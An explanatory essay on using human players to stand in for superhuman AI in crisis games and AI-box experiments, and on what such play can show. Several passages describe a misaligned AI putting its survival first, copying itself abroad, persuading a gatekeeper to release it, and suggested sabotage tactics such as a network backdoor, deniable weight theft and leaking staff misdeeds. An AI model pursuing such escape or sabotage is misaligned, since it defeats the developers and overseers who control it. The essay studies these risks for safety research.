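# Human role-players as stand-ins for superhuman AI systems

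## What it means for a person to play an AI

Researchers, officials and company staff sometimes rehearse the arrival of advanced AI in role-playing games. Each player plays a government, a company or some other actor, and in some games one player plays the AI system. That system is usually meant to become superhuman, which means it outperforms the best people at the tasks in question. Because the player is an ordinary person, how much people can learn about the AI from the game depends on which of its abilities a person can simulate.

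Steven Adler, an AI researcher, described one such game in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025). About a dozen people sat around a conference table. One played the US President, another the President's chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. The game followed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building AI, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable, including at training its own successors. A dice roll determined its values, and it ended up putting its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Adler acknowledged that his plans were "probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up".

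By then, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, was running the exercise regularly. Its *About Us* page reports more than 30 runs, with players from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as congressional staffers and journalists. A game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, which at Adler's pace allows at most eight rounds. It opens in April 2027 of the scenario, when a US company has just built an AI that outperforms any human programmer, and China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and is running its own copy. The designers start there because they consider their forecast close to robust only up to that point. Most games end with superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Cyberattacks happen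 in every game, an invasion of Taiwan happens occasionally, and a world war happens in a few games.

Games and forecasts influence each other. More than a dozen earlier exercises, with hundreds of players, informed the writing of *AI 2027*. Whatever those players thought of, or failed to think of, could have shaped the published forecast, so how well a person stands in for an AI matters beyond the game.

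### The table and the referee

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which people play governments, companies or other actors through an unfolding crisis. Players announce what their characters do and deal with the results, and the organisers can change the situation between turns. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which the second turn introduced a rival AI model with open weights, equal capabilities and few safety constraints. Players then lost the governance leverage they had held in the first turn.

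A referee, whom some games call the facilitator, adjudicator or game master, decides what each move achieves. If the AI player says the AI will copy itself to a server abroad, for example, the players can't test whether that would work, so the referee decides by judgement or with dice. An AI's success in a game therefore depends on both the player who thought of the move and the referee who found it credible.

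Organisers can script an AI that merely exists in the background, but an AI with aims of its own needs a player who can react to the others. A misaligned AI might drop a plan when a government grows suspicious, set two companies against each other, or behave impeccably until the scrutiny ends. Organisers can't script these reactions because they depend on what a dozen other people decide during the game. Adler says the role also gave him a sense of what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. This is useful, although it comes from a human's attempt at the role.

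How well a person must play an AI depends on the purpose of the game. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), who draw on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI futures, list both immersive learning and strategic forecasting among their keywords. Officials who want to practise making decisions under pressure need a plausible opponent, but forecasters who want to know what an advanced AI would do need one whose moves resemble the real thing, which is much harder to provide.

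### Turing's imitator and the Wizard of Oz

Turing described this difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), before the games existed. He proposed what he called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked how well a machine could do in the place of one of the players. He also considered the reverse, and wrote that a man who tried to pass for the machine would do very poorly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

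In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is too low by 100. A machine can imitate that delay and error by holding back, but a person pretending to be a machine cannot give the correct answer instantly, because that requires the ability they are pretending to have.

Turing remarked briefly that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. He was discussing the objection that his test was unfair to machines, which might think very differently from a man. He replied that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine played the game well anyway. That reply doesn't help someone who casts a person as an AI, because there the person does the pretending. A calculator solves the arithmetic problem, but organisers can lend a player an ability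 only if some device or other person already has it. Otherwise, everyone must agree to pretend that the player has it.

Designers of computer systems later turned the pretence into a research method. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person, the wizard, does some or all of the work of a system that nobody has built yet, and researchers watch how people use it. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2024) traces the practice to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested the idea of a self-service airline ticket kiosk. Kelley named the method in the early 1980s and used it to simulate a calendar program that understood ordinary language. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) explains that the method appeals to researchers because they can study a way of interacting with a system before they know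 how to build it. Designers of AI crisis games similarly want to study systems that they don't yet know how to build.

The method has limits, however, and its users wrote them down. Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Simulating speech systems*, reviewed the technique and suggested a general methodology for it. Riek later used criteria from Fraser and Gilbert, among others, to assess 54 experiments in human-robot interaction. The conditions appear in plain form in *Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook on spoken language systems that cites Fraser and Gilbert's survey:

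- A person must be able to imitate the system realistically, given human limitations.
- The designers must be able to specify in detail, before the experiments begin, how the future system will behave.
- The set-up must sustain the illusion that the wizard is a computer.

A superhuman AI fails the requirement about human limitations almost by definition. The handbook gives the example of a system that has to do heavy database work. An unconstrained simulation of it has little point, since no person could do the work in a realistic time. Even modest systems can be hard for a wizard to simulate. Schlögl and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers and designers who had used the method, and the most common problem, reported by nine of them, was delays caused by the wizard, even though some of those wizards only had to type a message and press enter.

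Yet in most of this work the wizard's weakness was a minor concern, because designers usually had to hold the wizard back. To imitate a speech recogniser that catches 95% of words, a wizard ought to mishear one word in twenty at random, which *Design by simulation* calls an almost impossible task. To sound like a machine, the wizard might speak through a device that strips out human intonation. Riek found that 90.7% of the robot experiments constrained what the wizard could produce. The imagined system was less able than the person playing it, and researchers developed many techniques for making a person seem less able than they are, very few of which help someone who has to seem more able.

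The handbook acknowledges that requiring a specification is somewhat circular, because one purpose of the simulation is to help produce that specification. The proposed solution is to repeat the experiment. In the first phase, the wizard acts with full human abilities. The designers use the results to draft a specification, constrain the wizard accordingly, and run the experiment again, until simulation and specification converge. This is sensible when engineers know roughly what they can build. With a superhuman AI, there is nothing yet to converge on, and a second game may only refine what the previous group imagined. Crisis games do have a partial specification. In the AI Futures exercise, the scenario determines how quickly the AI's abilities rise, so the player knows roughly how good the system is at research but must decide what it would do with that skill.

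Crisis games give up the illusion at the start. Everyone at the table knew that Adler was playing the AI. Wizard studies need the deception because they measure how people behave towards a machine, and people who know about the wizard may behave differently. The same concern applies to a crisis game meant to show how officials would treat an AI, because a player may trust, tease or bargain with a colleague in ways that would not carry over to software. If the game is meant to show what the AI could accomplish, losing the illusion matters much less, and human limitations are the main obstacle.

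### Performed and granted ability

Games can get around human limitations by stipulating that the AI has an ability, an option that Wizard of Oz studies mostly lack. It helps to have separate names for what the player does and what the game stipulates.

A performed ability is one that the person playing the AI has to use in the game. In the AI-box experiments, one person plays a confined AI and tries, in a text conversation, to persuade another to release it. Persuasion is a performed ability here because the player has to actually convince the other person, and a referee cannot rule that the attempt succeeded.

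A granted ability is one that the rules or the referee give to the AI player, who need not have it. Players can also grant one when the referee lets them decide the outcome. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter *The Real AI*, describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which the AI went conspicuously rogue. The players shut it down internationally and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because they thought the rogue system would probably outmanoeuvre everyone through social engineering, hacking or something they would never think of. They granted it this ability without anyone having to carry out a hack or say what it would be.

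That verdict may well be correct, but it is evidence of what a room of well-informed people believed about superintelligence, and many of them presumably believed it before the game began. The months of delay are more interesting because they came from people playing people, who tried to coordinate a shutdown across borders and found it slow. These players were much more like the people they represented than a human is like a superintelligence, so this part of the game had a better chance of teaching the players something they did not already think.

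A single move often mixes abilities the game grants with abilities the player has to perform. The game granted the AI's growing skill at AI research, so Adler never had to train a more powerful model, but he did have to decide what the AI should do with that skill. The mismatch grew as the game went on, because the AI improved every round while its plans still came from what he calls "plain old Steven Adler". It is widest in the final rounds, when most AI Futures games reach superintelligence and the player's choices matter most.

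### What a stand-in might lack

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that greater capability could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The natural comparison is between humans and other animals, since a chimpanzee could not write a thesis even with a great deal of extra time.

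A person playing an AI falls short in all three respects, though not equally badly. On speed, a 30-minute round that stands for three months compresses about 2,200 hours by a factor of more than 4,000. This affects every player, but it limits the AI player far more, because an AI could work through all three months, while a real president would spend much of that time asleep or busy with other matters. Still, a person could have had the missing thoughts with more time, and organisers can at least try to provide more time, or more people to play the AI's many copies.

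Quality superintelligence is harder to play, because neither a longer round nor a bigger team will produce a plan that is beyond human invention. Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so a system that is at first only fast may not stay that way. In a game that covers a year or two of rapid AI progress, a player might start by portraying a very quick programmer and finish by portraying something that no one at the table can understand.

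The gap between a human player's abilities and those of the AI they play varies by skill, and in some skills current models are already ahead of people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. At Google DeepMind, however, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Players now have to imagine rather little to grant an AI superhuman programming ability, and a good deal more to grant it the ability to outmanoeuvre every government in the game.

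## Why a person cannot supply a smarter agent's strategies

A referee can give the person playing the AI more computing power or a stolen password, but a human still has to decide how the AI uses them. A short argument, usually illustrated with a chess computer, suggests that no person can make these decisions as well as the AI would.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and it played far better than the engineers who built it. If one of those engineers could always have predicted its next move, that engineer could have made the same moves against Kasparov and played as well as Deep Blue. Nobody on the team could play that well, so nobody could always predict its moves.

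*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns this reasoning into a proof by contradiction. Yampolskiy defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition nobody is, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and they will sometimes get a particular move right. They may even be right where the machine is wrong. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a puzzle that its author and a friend spent hours on and were convinced was a draw. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, evaluated the position differently until they stepped through its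 own line move by move. The author recalls this happening only once. A person playing the AI may have such a moment too, but a plan that runs for two years of a scenario needs many good moves in a row.

A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, raised the different objection that anyone could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. This is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Nobody can yet do the same for a future AI, because its program doesn't exist.

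The person playing the AI cannot consistently make moves as good as a real AI's, even though the moves don't have to be the same. Anyone who could would be as good a strategist as the AI, and the game assumes that nobody is.

### Vinge's law

Novelists have the same problem. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law* gives the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's later wording of the rule, which is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author would have to be as smart as such a character to know how the character would think.

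Vinge concluded from the rejection that writers should keep such characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. The AI Futures exercise starts with the AI in something like childhood, but most games continue until it is superintelligent, so the player can't keep portraying it as a child.

Yudkowsky lists three ways in which an author can cheat the law a little, and they transfer unevenly to a game:

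- An author can go back and plant a useful object in an earlier chapter. An AI player can't, because the earlier rounds are over and other people took part in them.
- An author can give the character only those puzzles that the character can solve. Organisers have some control over this through the scenario, but a dozen other players keep setting new puzzles.
- An author can declare that an idea which seems brilliant actually works. Referees do this all the time.

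Plans that seem brilliant often fail in practice, so a referee who lets them succeed too easily can make an ordinary player look like a genius. A strict referee, who asks for example exactly how the AI gets past a building's guards, may limit the AI to strategies the player can explain.

Arbital also cites the novelist Larry Niven, who observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, although superhumanly intelligent characters remain very hard to write. An author can therefore make a character seem quick by working on the puzzle for a long time, but a player in a half-hour round has little time to do the same.

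### Where the argument holds

Vingean unpredictability is the inability to predict the exact moves of an agent smarter than oneself, even when one can predict that it will succeed. It is the classic cause of a broader condition that *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when the people facing it cannot imagine all of its possible strategies. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice cannot imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

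An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter. It may surprise people by searching among possibilities they find hard to handle, yet still be less competent than they are overall. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. A bizarre move in a game is therefore weak evidence that the player has captured something superhuman.

The argument applies only in rich domains, which Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes as those where more computing power keeps leading to improvements on the best solution so far. Noughts and crosses isn't rich because people can explore all of it. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can play perfectly, so even a superintelligence can only draw against them, and a person could play in its place just as well. Some very hard problems aren't rich either. If a problem has one good solution among countless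 useless ones, and there are no clues about where to look, an advanced AI might do no better than a person.

A game limits an agent's strategies only while the agent has no way to act outside it. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent. An AI in a crisis game starts out in the larger world, where it can reach other people's computers and appeal to their motives.

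In a stronger form of the condition, called strong uncontainability, an agent can win in ways that people could not invent and would not understand if they saw them in advance. Yudkowsky asks how someone in the 11th century would cool a house. They might think of running river water over the nearby surfaces, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they would not know the physics that explains why it works. Even if the person playing the AI in a game hit on a strategy that people could not understand, the referee would probably rule that it failed.

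### Predicting the result without the moves

Perhaps a game doesn't need to reproduce the AI's moves, as long as it reaches a plausible result. People can often predict the outcome of a smarter agent's actions. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which piece it would move next, but they knew that it would try to win. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, people who face a sufficiently intelligent program become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. They can also predict some intermediate aims. Yampolskiy thinks that an AI's final goals could be completely arbitrary, but that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which help with almost any purpose. A player can fairly assume that a misaligned AI would want more computing power, even without knowing how it would get it.

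The referee could then announce that the AI has achieved its goal. That may be enough for a rehearsal, but it can't show where a government could have stopped the AI, because that depends on the steps the AI took. Bribing a technician leaves different traces from exploiting a software flaw, and the people playing the government need traces they can notice.

A series of individually plausible steps also may not be plausible as a whole, as a thought experiment from Arbital shows. In it, a weak chess player assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and the player has no idea which is best, 5% for each is reasonable. Another opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On every turn, the player has exactly the same expectations about the next move from either opponent, yet expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep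 Blue. A surprising move by Deep Blue suggests that the move is better than the player realized, while the same move by RandomBlue suggests a blunder. The player can expect the same moves but different results because nobody can work out in advance where every sequence of moves leads.

A person playing an AI risks playing like RandomBlue, choosing moves that a superintelligence might make but that may not add up to a workable plan. For example, the player might have the AI copy itself to a foreign server and quietly befriend a general, and the other participants may find each move convincing without knowing whether the two would work together. When the player does something odd, the referee has to treat it as either brilliant or a mistake, usually with no independent way to tell which.

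Even the prediction that the smarter side wins holds only under some conditions. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal described beating Stockfish when the engine played without a queen. By the standard piece values, the engine started with 30 points of material against 39. Many of its traps worked, but titotal traded pieces at every opportunity. Once the bishops and knights are gone, the count is 18 against 27, which raises titotal's advantage from 30% to 50%, and the simpler board gives the engine fewer chances for tricks.

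An AI at the start of a crisis may have no army and may run on servers that other people can unplug. Arbital's contributors think a sufficiently powerful AI might overcome handicaps of this size, for instance by taking over the stock market within a month, starting with $1,000. Chess games played at a handicap can't show whether they are right, because nobody knows how many missing queens would be equivalent to a missing army. A referee who simply rules that the AI wins is assuming that it can overcome such handicaps.

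### Moves that people had not found

The argument so far shows that people would miss some of a smarter agent's moves. Machines have now surpassed people in enough fields to give some empirical idea of how much people miss.

The best-known case is from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to several commentators. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the chance of a person choosing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move, which showed that people still had a blind spot after studying Go for well over two thousand years. Two games later, Lee won his only game of the match after playing a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely, so the stronger player had a blind spot too.

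Mathematicians had a similar experience in 2026. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that one of them compared an AI result on the equations of fluid motion to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, users told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem, and it produced the proof after one.

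The same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that any map built from polynomials can be undone by another such map if it meets a certain condition. A single map that meets the condition but can't be undone would refute it. Checking a candidate is a routine matter of calculating a determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Mathematicians had worked on the problem since 1939, but they verified the answer by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

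People disagree about how much insight such results required. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* relays the view that the Jacobian result mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", too many for people to check alone. On that view, the AI searched more widely than people could but did not necessarily understand more. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), thought Claude's early work on the Riemann hypothesis showed that it could do interesting research beyond solving the problems people give it. This disagreement matters less for role-players than for mathematicians, because no role-player would have produced the answer either way.

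The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved in November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its library endorsed it the next day. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that people found it almost unreadable.

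The proof's length is poor evidence of ideas beyond human understanding, because Alpöge admitted to making it long for fun and expected most of it to be unnecessary. So although the proof looks like an air conditioner in the 11th century, a solution that works and that people can't follow, the Jacobian result is a clearer example. It shows that people can fail for 87 years to find something they recognise almost at once when they see it.

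### From the board to politics

In Go and mathematics, a program can check quickly and with few resources whether an attempt has worked. AlphaGo improved by playing millions of games against itself, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof. Political strategies can't be tested this way, because nobody can stage a million coups to see which ones succeed. An AI can practice against a simulated government, but then it learns to beat the simulation, and what it learns may not work against a real government.

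This makes good political strategies harder to find, although there may be just as many of them. *What is Vinge's principle?* names geopolitics as a rich domain because its known mechanics set no absolute limit on what an agent could achieve. It adds that any domain in which people keep discovering better strategies must be rich. Politics passes this test, which is a reasonable one. But people discovered many of those strategies through trial and error, sometimes over generations. The test therefore shows that there are better strategies than the ones humans have found, but not how quickly an AI could find them.

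Yampolskiy quotes arguments for and against the view that AI will find strategies people cannot recognize. Supporters point out that human psychology is complicated and that the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. They add that people in the 10th century could not have predicted the limits of what people in the 20th could do, although both were the same species. Doubters reply that people know some domains very well, and that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

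In the comparison between centuries, the 20th century's advantage came from a thousand years of accumulated experiments as well as from thinking. An AI in a game that covers two years has less time for experiments. It would need few experiments to find flaws in software, which it can test on its own copy, but many more to learn how a particular government's cabinet behaves under threat. If so, a human stand-in is likely to miss more of the AI's hacking than of its diplomacy.

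### Can chaos limit a superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that some tasks may be so hard that intelligence hardly helps. An AI can't play noughts and crosses better than people, who already play perfectly. It may also be unable to do much better than people in a chaotic system, where small uncertainties grow exponentially until they overwhelm any forecast. Weather simulations, for example, are less accurate than historical averages for the place after about 10 days.

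AI Impacts worked through an example with an idealised pinball machine. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. Suppose the ball's position is uncertain by a tiny amount d:

1. Because the disc is curved, the uncertainty d changes the angle at which the ball meets the surface by at least d/R.
2. The bounce doubles this, so the possible paths leave the disc at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
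3. By the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next disc, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least 2L/R, which is 5. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the size of an atom, has grown by a factor of 5¹² to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disc. Nobody can place a ball more precisely than to within the size of an atom, so nobody can predict the thirteenth bounce. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

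Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over a long period. They say that it remains partly unsolved how much chaos in single neurons affects a whole person's behaviour.

Critics of the pinball example replied that predicting a system and controlling it are different tasks. AI Impacts itself notes that professional players avoid the chaotic part of the board by repeatedly catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up the same well-understood ramp. Without intervention, the ball's path may be unpredictable after 12 bounces, but a good player intervenes before then. A player who cared only about the score could also ignore the rules and steer the ball with a magnet. An agent that can observe and correct quickly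 needs much less foresight. Control systems manage the extremely chaotic plasma in fusion experiments this way.

The critics are right that a limit on prediction doesn't establish a limit on power. An AI that wants a treaty to fail doesn't need to predict every minister's reaction if it can watch the talks and intervene when they start to go well. But this requires access and frequent action. If a misaligned AI is trying to stay hidden, each intervention risks exposing it, and it may learn of a private conversation too late to respond.

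The chaos argument slightly strengthens the case for human stand-ins. Where nobody can see far ahead, a person who improvises from round to round falls less far short of the AI. This doesn't apply to computers, which engineers design to behave predictably, or to research.

### Strategies the players missed

The AI Futures Project has some direct evidence of what its players failed to think of. A reader of *AI 2027* asked why Agent-4, the scenario's misaligned AI, does so little when its company catches it. Agent-4 lets a committee lock the shared memory it uses, although it is responsible for the company's cybersecurity and could have read the committee's discussions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, answered that Agent-4 might be very good at AI research and much worse at office politics, and that escaping earlier would have been extremely risky.

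The reader then proposed several strategies for Agent-4 that seemed low-risk. It could have planted a backdoor in the company network, let a competitor steal its weights in a way it could later deny, or weakened the company's cautious faction by leaking its members' misdeeds. Kokotajlo conceded that none of this had happened in the group's games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He found the strategies plausible but doubted that the backdoor and the theft were low-risk, and called the objection the best the group had received so far.

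All of these are human ideas, so the Deep Blue argument doesn't explain why they were missing. A player with half an hour per round may not have thought of them, or may have judged them too dangerous. More time and a better-prepared player could fix that. Strategies that no human could invent would also be missing, but no reader could point them out.

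## What human play can prove about a stronger AI

A person playing the AI will miss some of its strategies, but the ones they find can still be evidence of what it could do. If an ordinary player can talk a guard into opening a door, a more persuasive AI should be able to as well. On this reasoning, human play sets a lower bound on what the AI could do, though the AI may be capable of far more. This is probably the best reason to take a win by a person playing the AI seriously, but it only works under conditions that many games don't meet.

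### The lower-bound argument

Take a plan to be a complete set of instructions for one side, including how to answer whatever the opponents do. Let W(p) be the probability that plan p wins against certain opponents under certain rules. The human player chooses a plan h, and the AI chooses a plan a. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every plan open to the human is also open to the AI, and works at least as well when the AI carries it out. The AI could therefore copy h and win with a probability of at least W(h).
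2. The AI chooses among plans at least as well as the human does, so it won't settle for anything worse than h.
3. The AI faces the same opponents under the same rules.
4. Therefore W(a) ≥ W(h).

A stronger AI that can always fall back on a human player's plan, and can tell when another plan is better, will do at least as well as the human's plan would. This argument doesn't require knowing which plan the AI would choose, so it holds despite Vingean unpredictability, the inability to predict exactly what a smarter agent will do.

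An AI with more options than a person is not bound to do better, because it also has to choose well among them, a step that is easy to leave out. The best plan in a large set is at least as good as the best plan in a smaller set inside it, but no real agent always picks the best plan, and extra options create more ways to go wrong. An AI that knows a thousand ways to approach a minister, and picks among them badly, may do worse than a person who knows one good way.

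People usually want to apply the bound to real governments and companies. The game doesn't have to match the real world exactly for this to work. If real defenders are weaker than the players were, or the world allows moves that the rules forbade, the AI will have an easier task than the human did, so the bound still holds. It fails when the AI's role was easier in the game than it would be in the real world.

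### How the conditions fail

A human player has a body, a face that the other players know and often a history with them. They also have legal standing, so they can sign a lease or sue for breach of contract. An AI has none of these by default, so it can't directly use a plan that relies on them. It can sometimes find a substitute, such as paying someone to sign the lease, but that adds a step that can fail and a person who may reveal the plan.

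Friendship is harder to spot, because it can affect the result without anyone mentioning it. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes an AI-box experiment in which the gatekeeper, who decides whether the confined AI goes free, lived with the person playing the AI. The gatekeeper, who wrote the account, admitted that the housemate knew them well, but thought that an AI able to read all their chat logs would too. An AI may know a gatekeeper that well, but it is less clear that it would have a housemate's goodwill, or that the gatekeeper would be as reluctant to disappoint it.

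An AI may make worse choices than the person in one area while being far better in others. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, that the misaligned AI in *AI 2027* might be brilliant at AI research and poor at office politics. If so, a human player's political successes would not show that the AI could do as well. An AI trained not to lie will also do worse at lying than a person who lies freely. In that case, the person's success shows only what the AI could do if it tried.

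Opponents in a game may try less hard than real defenders would. A gatekeeper knows that nothing dangerous can get out, and one reader of the housemates' game suspected that some gatekeepers want to lose so that people take AI safety more seriously. Someone replied that the AI player has handicaps too, including a two-hour limit and no way to escape except by consent. Both points are fair, but nobody has measured either effect, so it is unclear which is larger.

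Real defenders may also have better tools than the players did. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a Washington exercise in which the players unplugged every AI, including any that might have opposed the rogue one, and suggests that this hurt them. Under what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, if people solve alignment, AI systems on their side can fight just as hard as a rogue AI, and the outcome depends on the numbers on each side. If so, beating a room of unaided people shows little about beating people with AI allies. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* expresses less confidence in this assumption, because allies that only follow simple, predictable orders might lose to a rogue AI that acts at superhuman speed.

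Like weak opponents, generous rules make a win less informative, because a plan that succeeds under them may fail elsewhere. If a referee lets the AI copy itself abroad on a single dice roll, its player never has to rent servers or move the files, and no one gets a chance to notice.

The argument doesn't apply to granted abilities, because the human never had a plan that worked. If the rules say that the AI can break into any network, and the AI player then wins, the game shows at most that an AI with this ability could win, not that a real AI would have it. When a plan mixes granted and performed abilities, only the performed part sets a bound. For example, if a player actually persuades the person playing the president to share a password, and the referee simply declares the resulting hack a success, the game is evidence only about persuasion.

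### Possible, frequent and wanted

When a human playing the AI wins, the result gives very different degrees of support to the claims that an AI could do the same, that it would often succeed and that it would want to try. These claims are easy to conflate.

One fair example is enough to show that text on a screen can make a forewarned person release an AI. The gatekeeper in the housemates' game first insisted that losing was impossible, at least against someone of roughly equal ability, and then lost. But this shows only that a plan worked once, against one opponent.

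Measuring how often such a plan would work requires a fair sample of games, and the games players choose to report are not a fair sample. One commenter who had won as gatekeeper wondered whether people don't bother to report games that the gatekeeper predictably wins. As a hypothetical example, if ten published reports include five AI wins, the AI seems to win half the time. But if gatekeepers also won forty unreported games, the real rate is 10%. Organisers of crisis games also choose where the story begins, so their results can show at most how often things go wrong from that point on.

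Human play can hardly test what an AI would want. In Adler's game, the AI put its own survival first because of a dice roll, so its misaligned actions are no evidence that real training would produce such an AI. The chance of an AI takeover is the chance that an AI tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A human player's record is evidence only about the chance of success.

### Why wins count for more than losses

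Even when every condition holds, organisers do not know W(h), because they see only wins and losses. They can infer very different things from a win than from a loss.

Suppose that, in a hypothetical example, a player takes the AI's role in ten similar games and wins none of them. If the player's true chance of winning each game is w, the chance of winning none is (1 − w)¹⁰. This equals 5% when w is about 26%, and is smaller for any higher w. The player's win rate is therefore below about 26%, with 95% confidence.

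A human player's low win rate doesn't limit how often a stronger AI could win. The AI's rate is at least as high as the player's under the lower-bound argument, but it could be anything up to 100%. More games wouldn't change this. A player who lost 1,000 games in a row would have a win rate below about 0.3%, but the AI could still win every time. The losses would limit the AI's rate if the AI were no better than the player, or if the player had already played as well as anyone could, as in noughts and crosses. Neither is likely in a game about superhuman AI.

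Suppose the player wins four of the ten games. Ten games are too few to show that the player's true win rate is close to 40%, since a player with a true rate of 15% would win four or more about one time in twenty. We can say with 95% confidence that the player's rate is above about 15%, and if the conditions hold, so is the AI's.

The lower limit may fall once the organisers look at how the player won. Suppose two of the wins depended on an old friendship with an opponent, and a third on a hack that the referee granted. Counting those three as losses leaves one win in ten, and the limit falls from 15% to about 0.5%. The remaining win still shows that the AI could succeed, but the limit is now too low to be a useful guide to how often it would. The calculation also assumes that the ten games are independent, which they aren't if the same opponents come back and learn from each defeat.

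If a person playing the AI wins fairly, the test has shown that the defence can be beaten, and that finding still holds for a stronger AI. Repeated losses are harder to interpret, because the defence may only be good enough to stop a person.

### People in place of AI debaters

AI safety researchers ran into the same asymmetry when they used people to test a method called debate. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The judge may not know the answer, but each debater can help itself win by exposing the other's lies. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the systems should learn to tell the truth.

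*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed having people play the AI debaters, because no AI system at the time could hold such a debate in ordinary language. This is a variant of the Wizard of Oz technique in which everyone knows about the substitution. One person defends the true answer and the other lies. The experimenters know the truth and observe which debater the judge believes.

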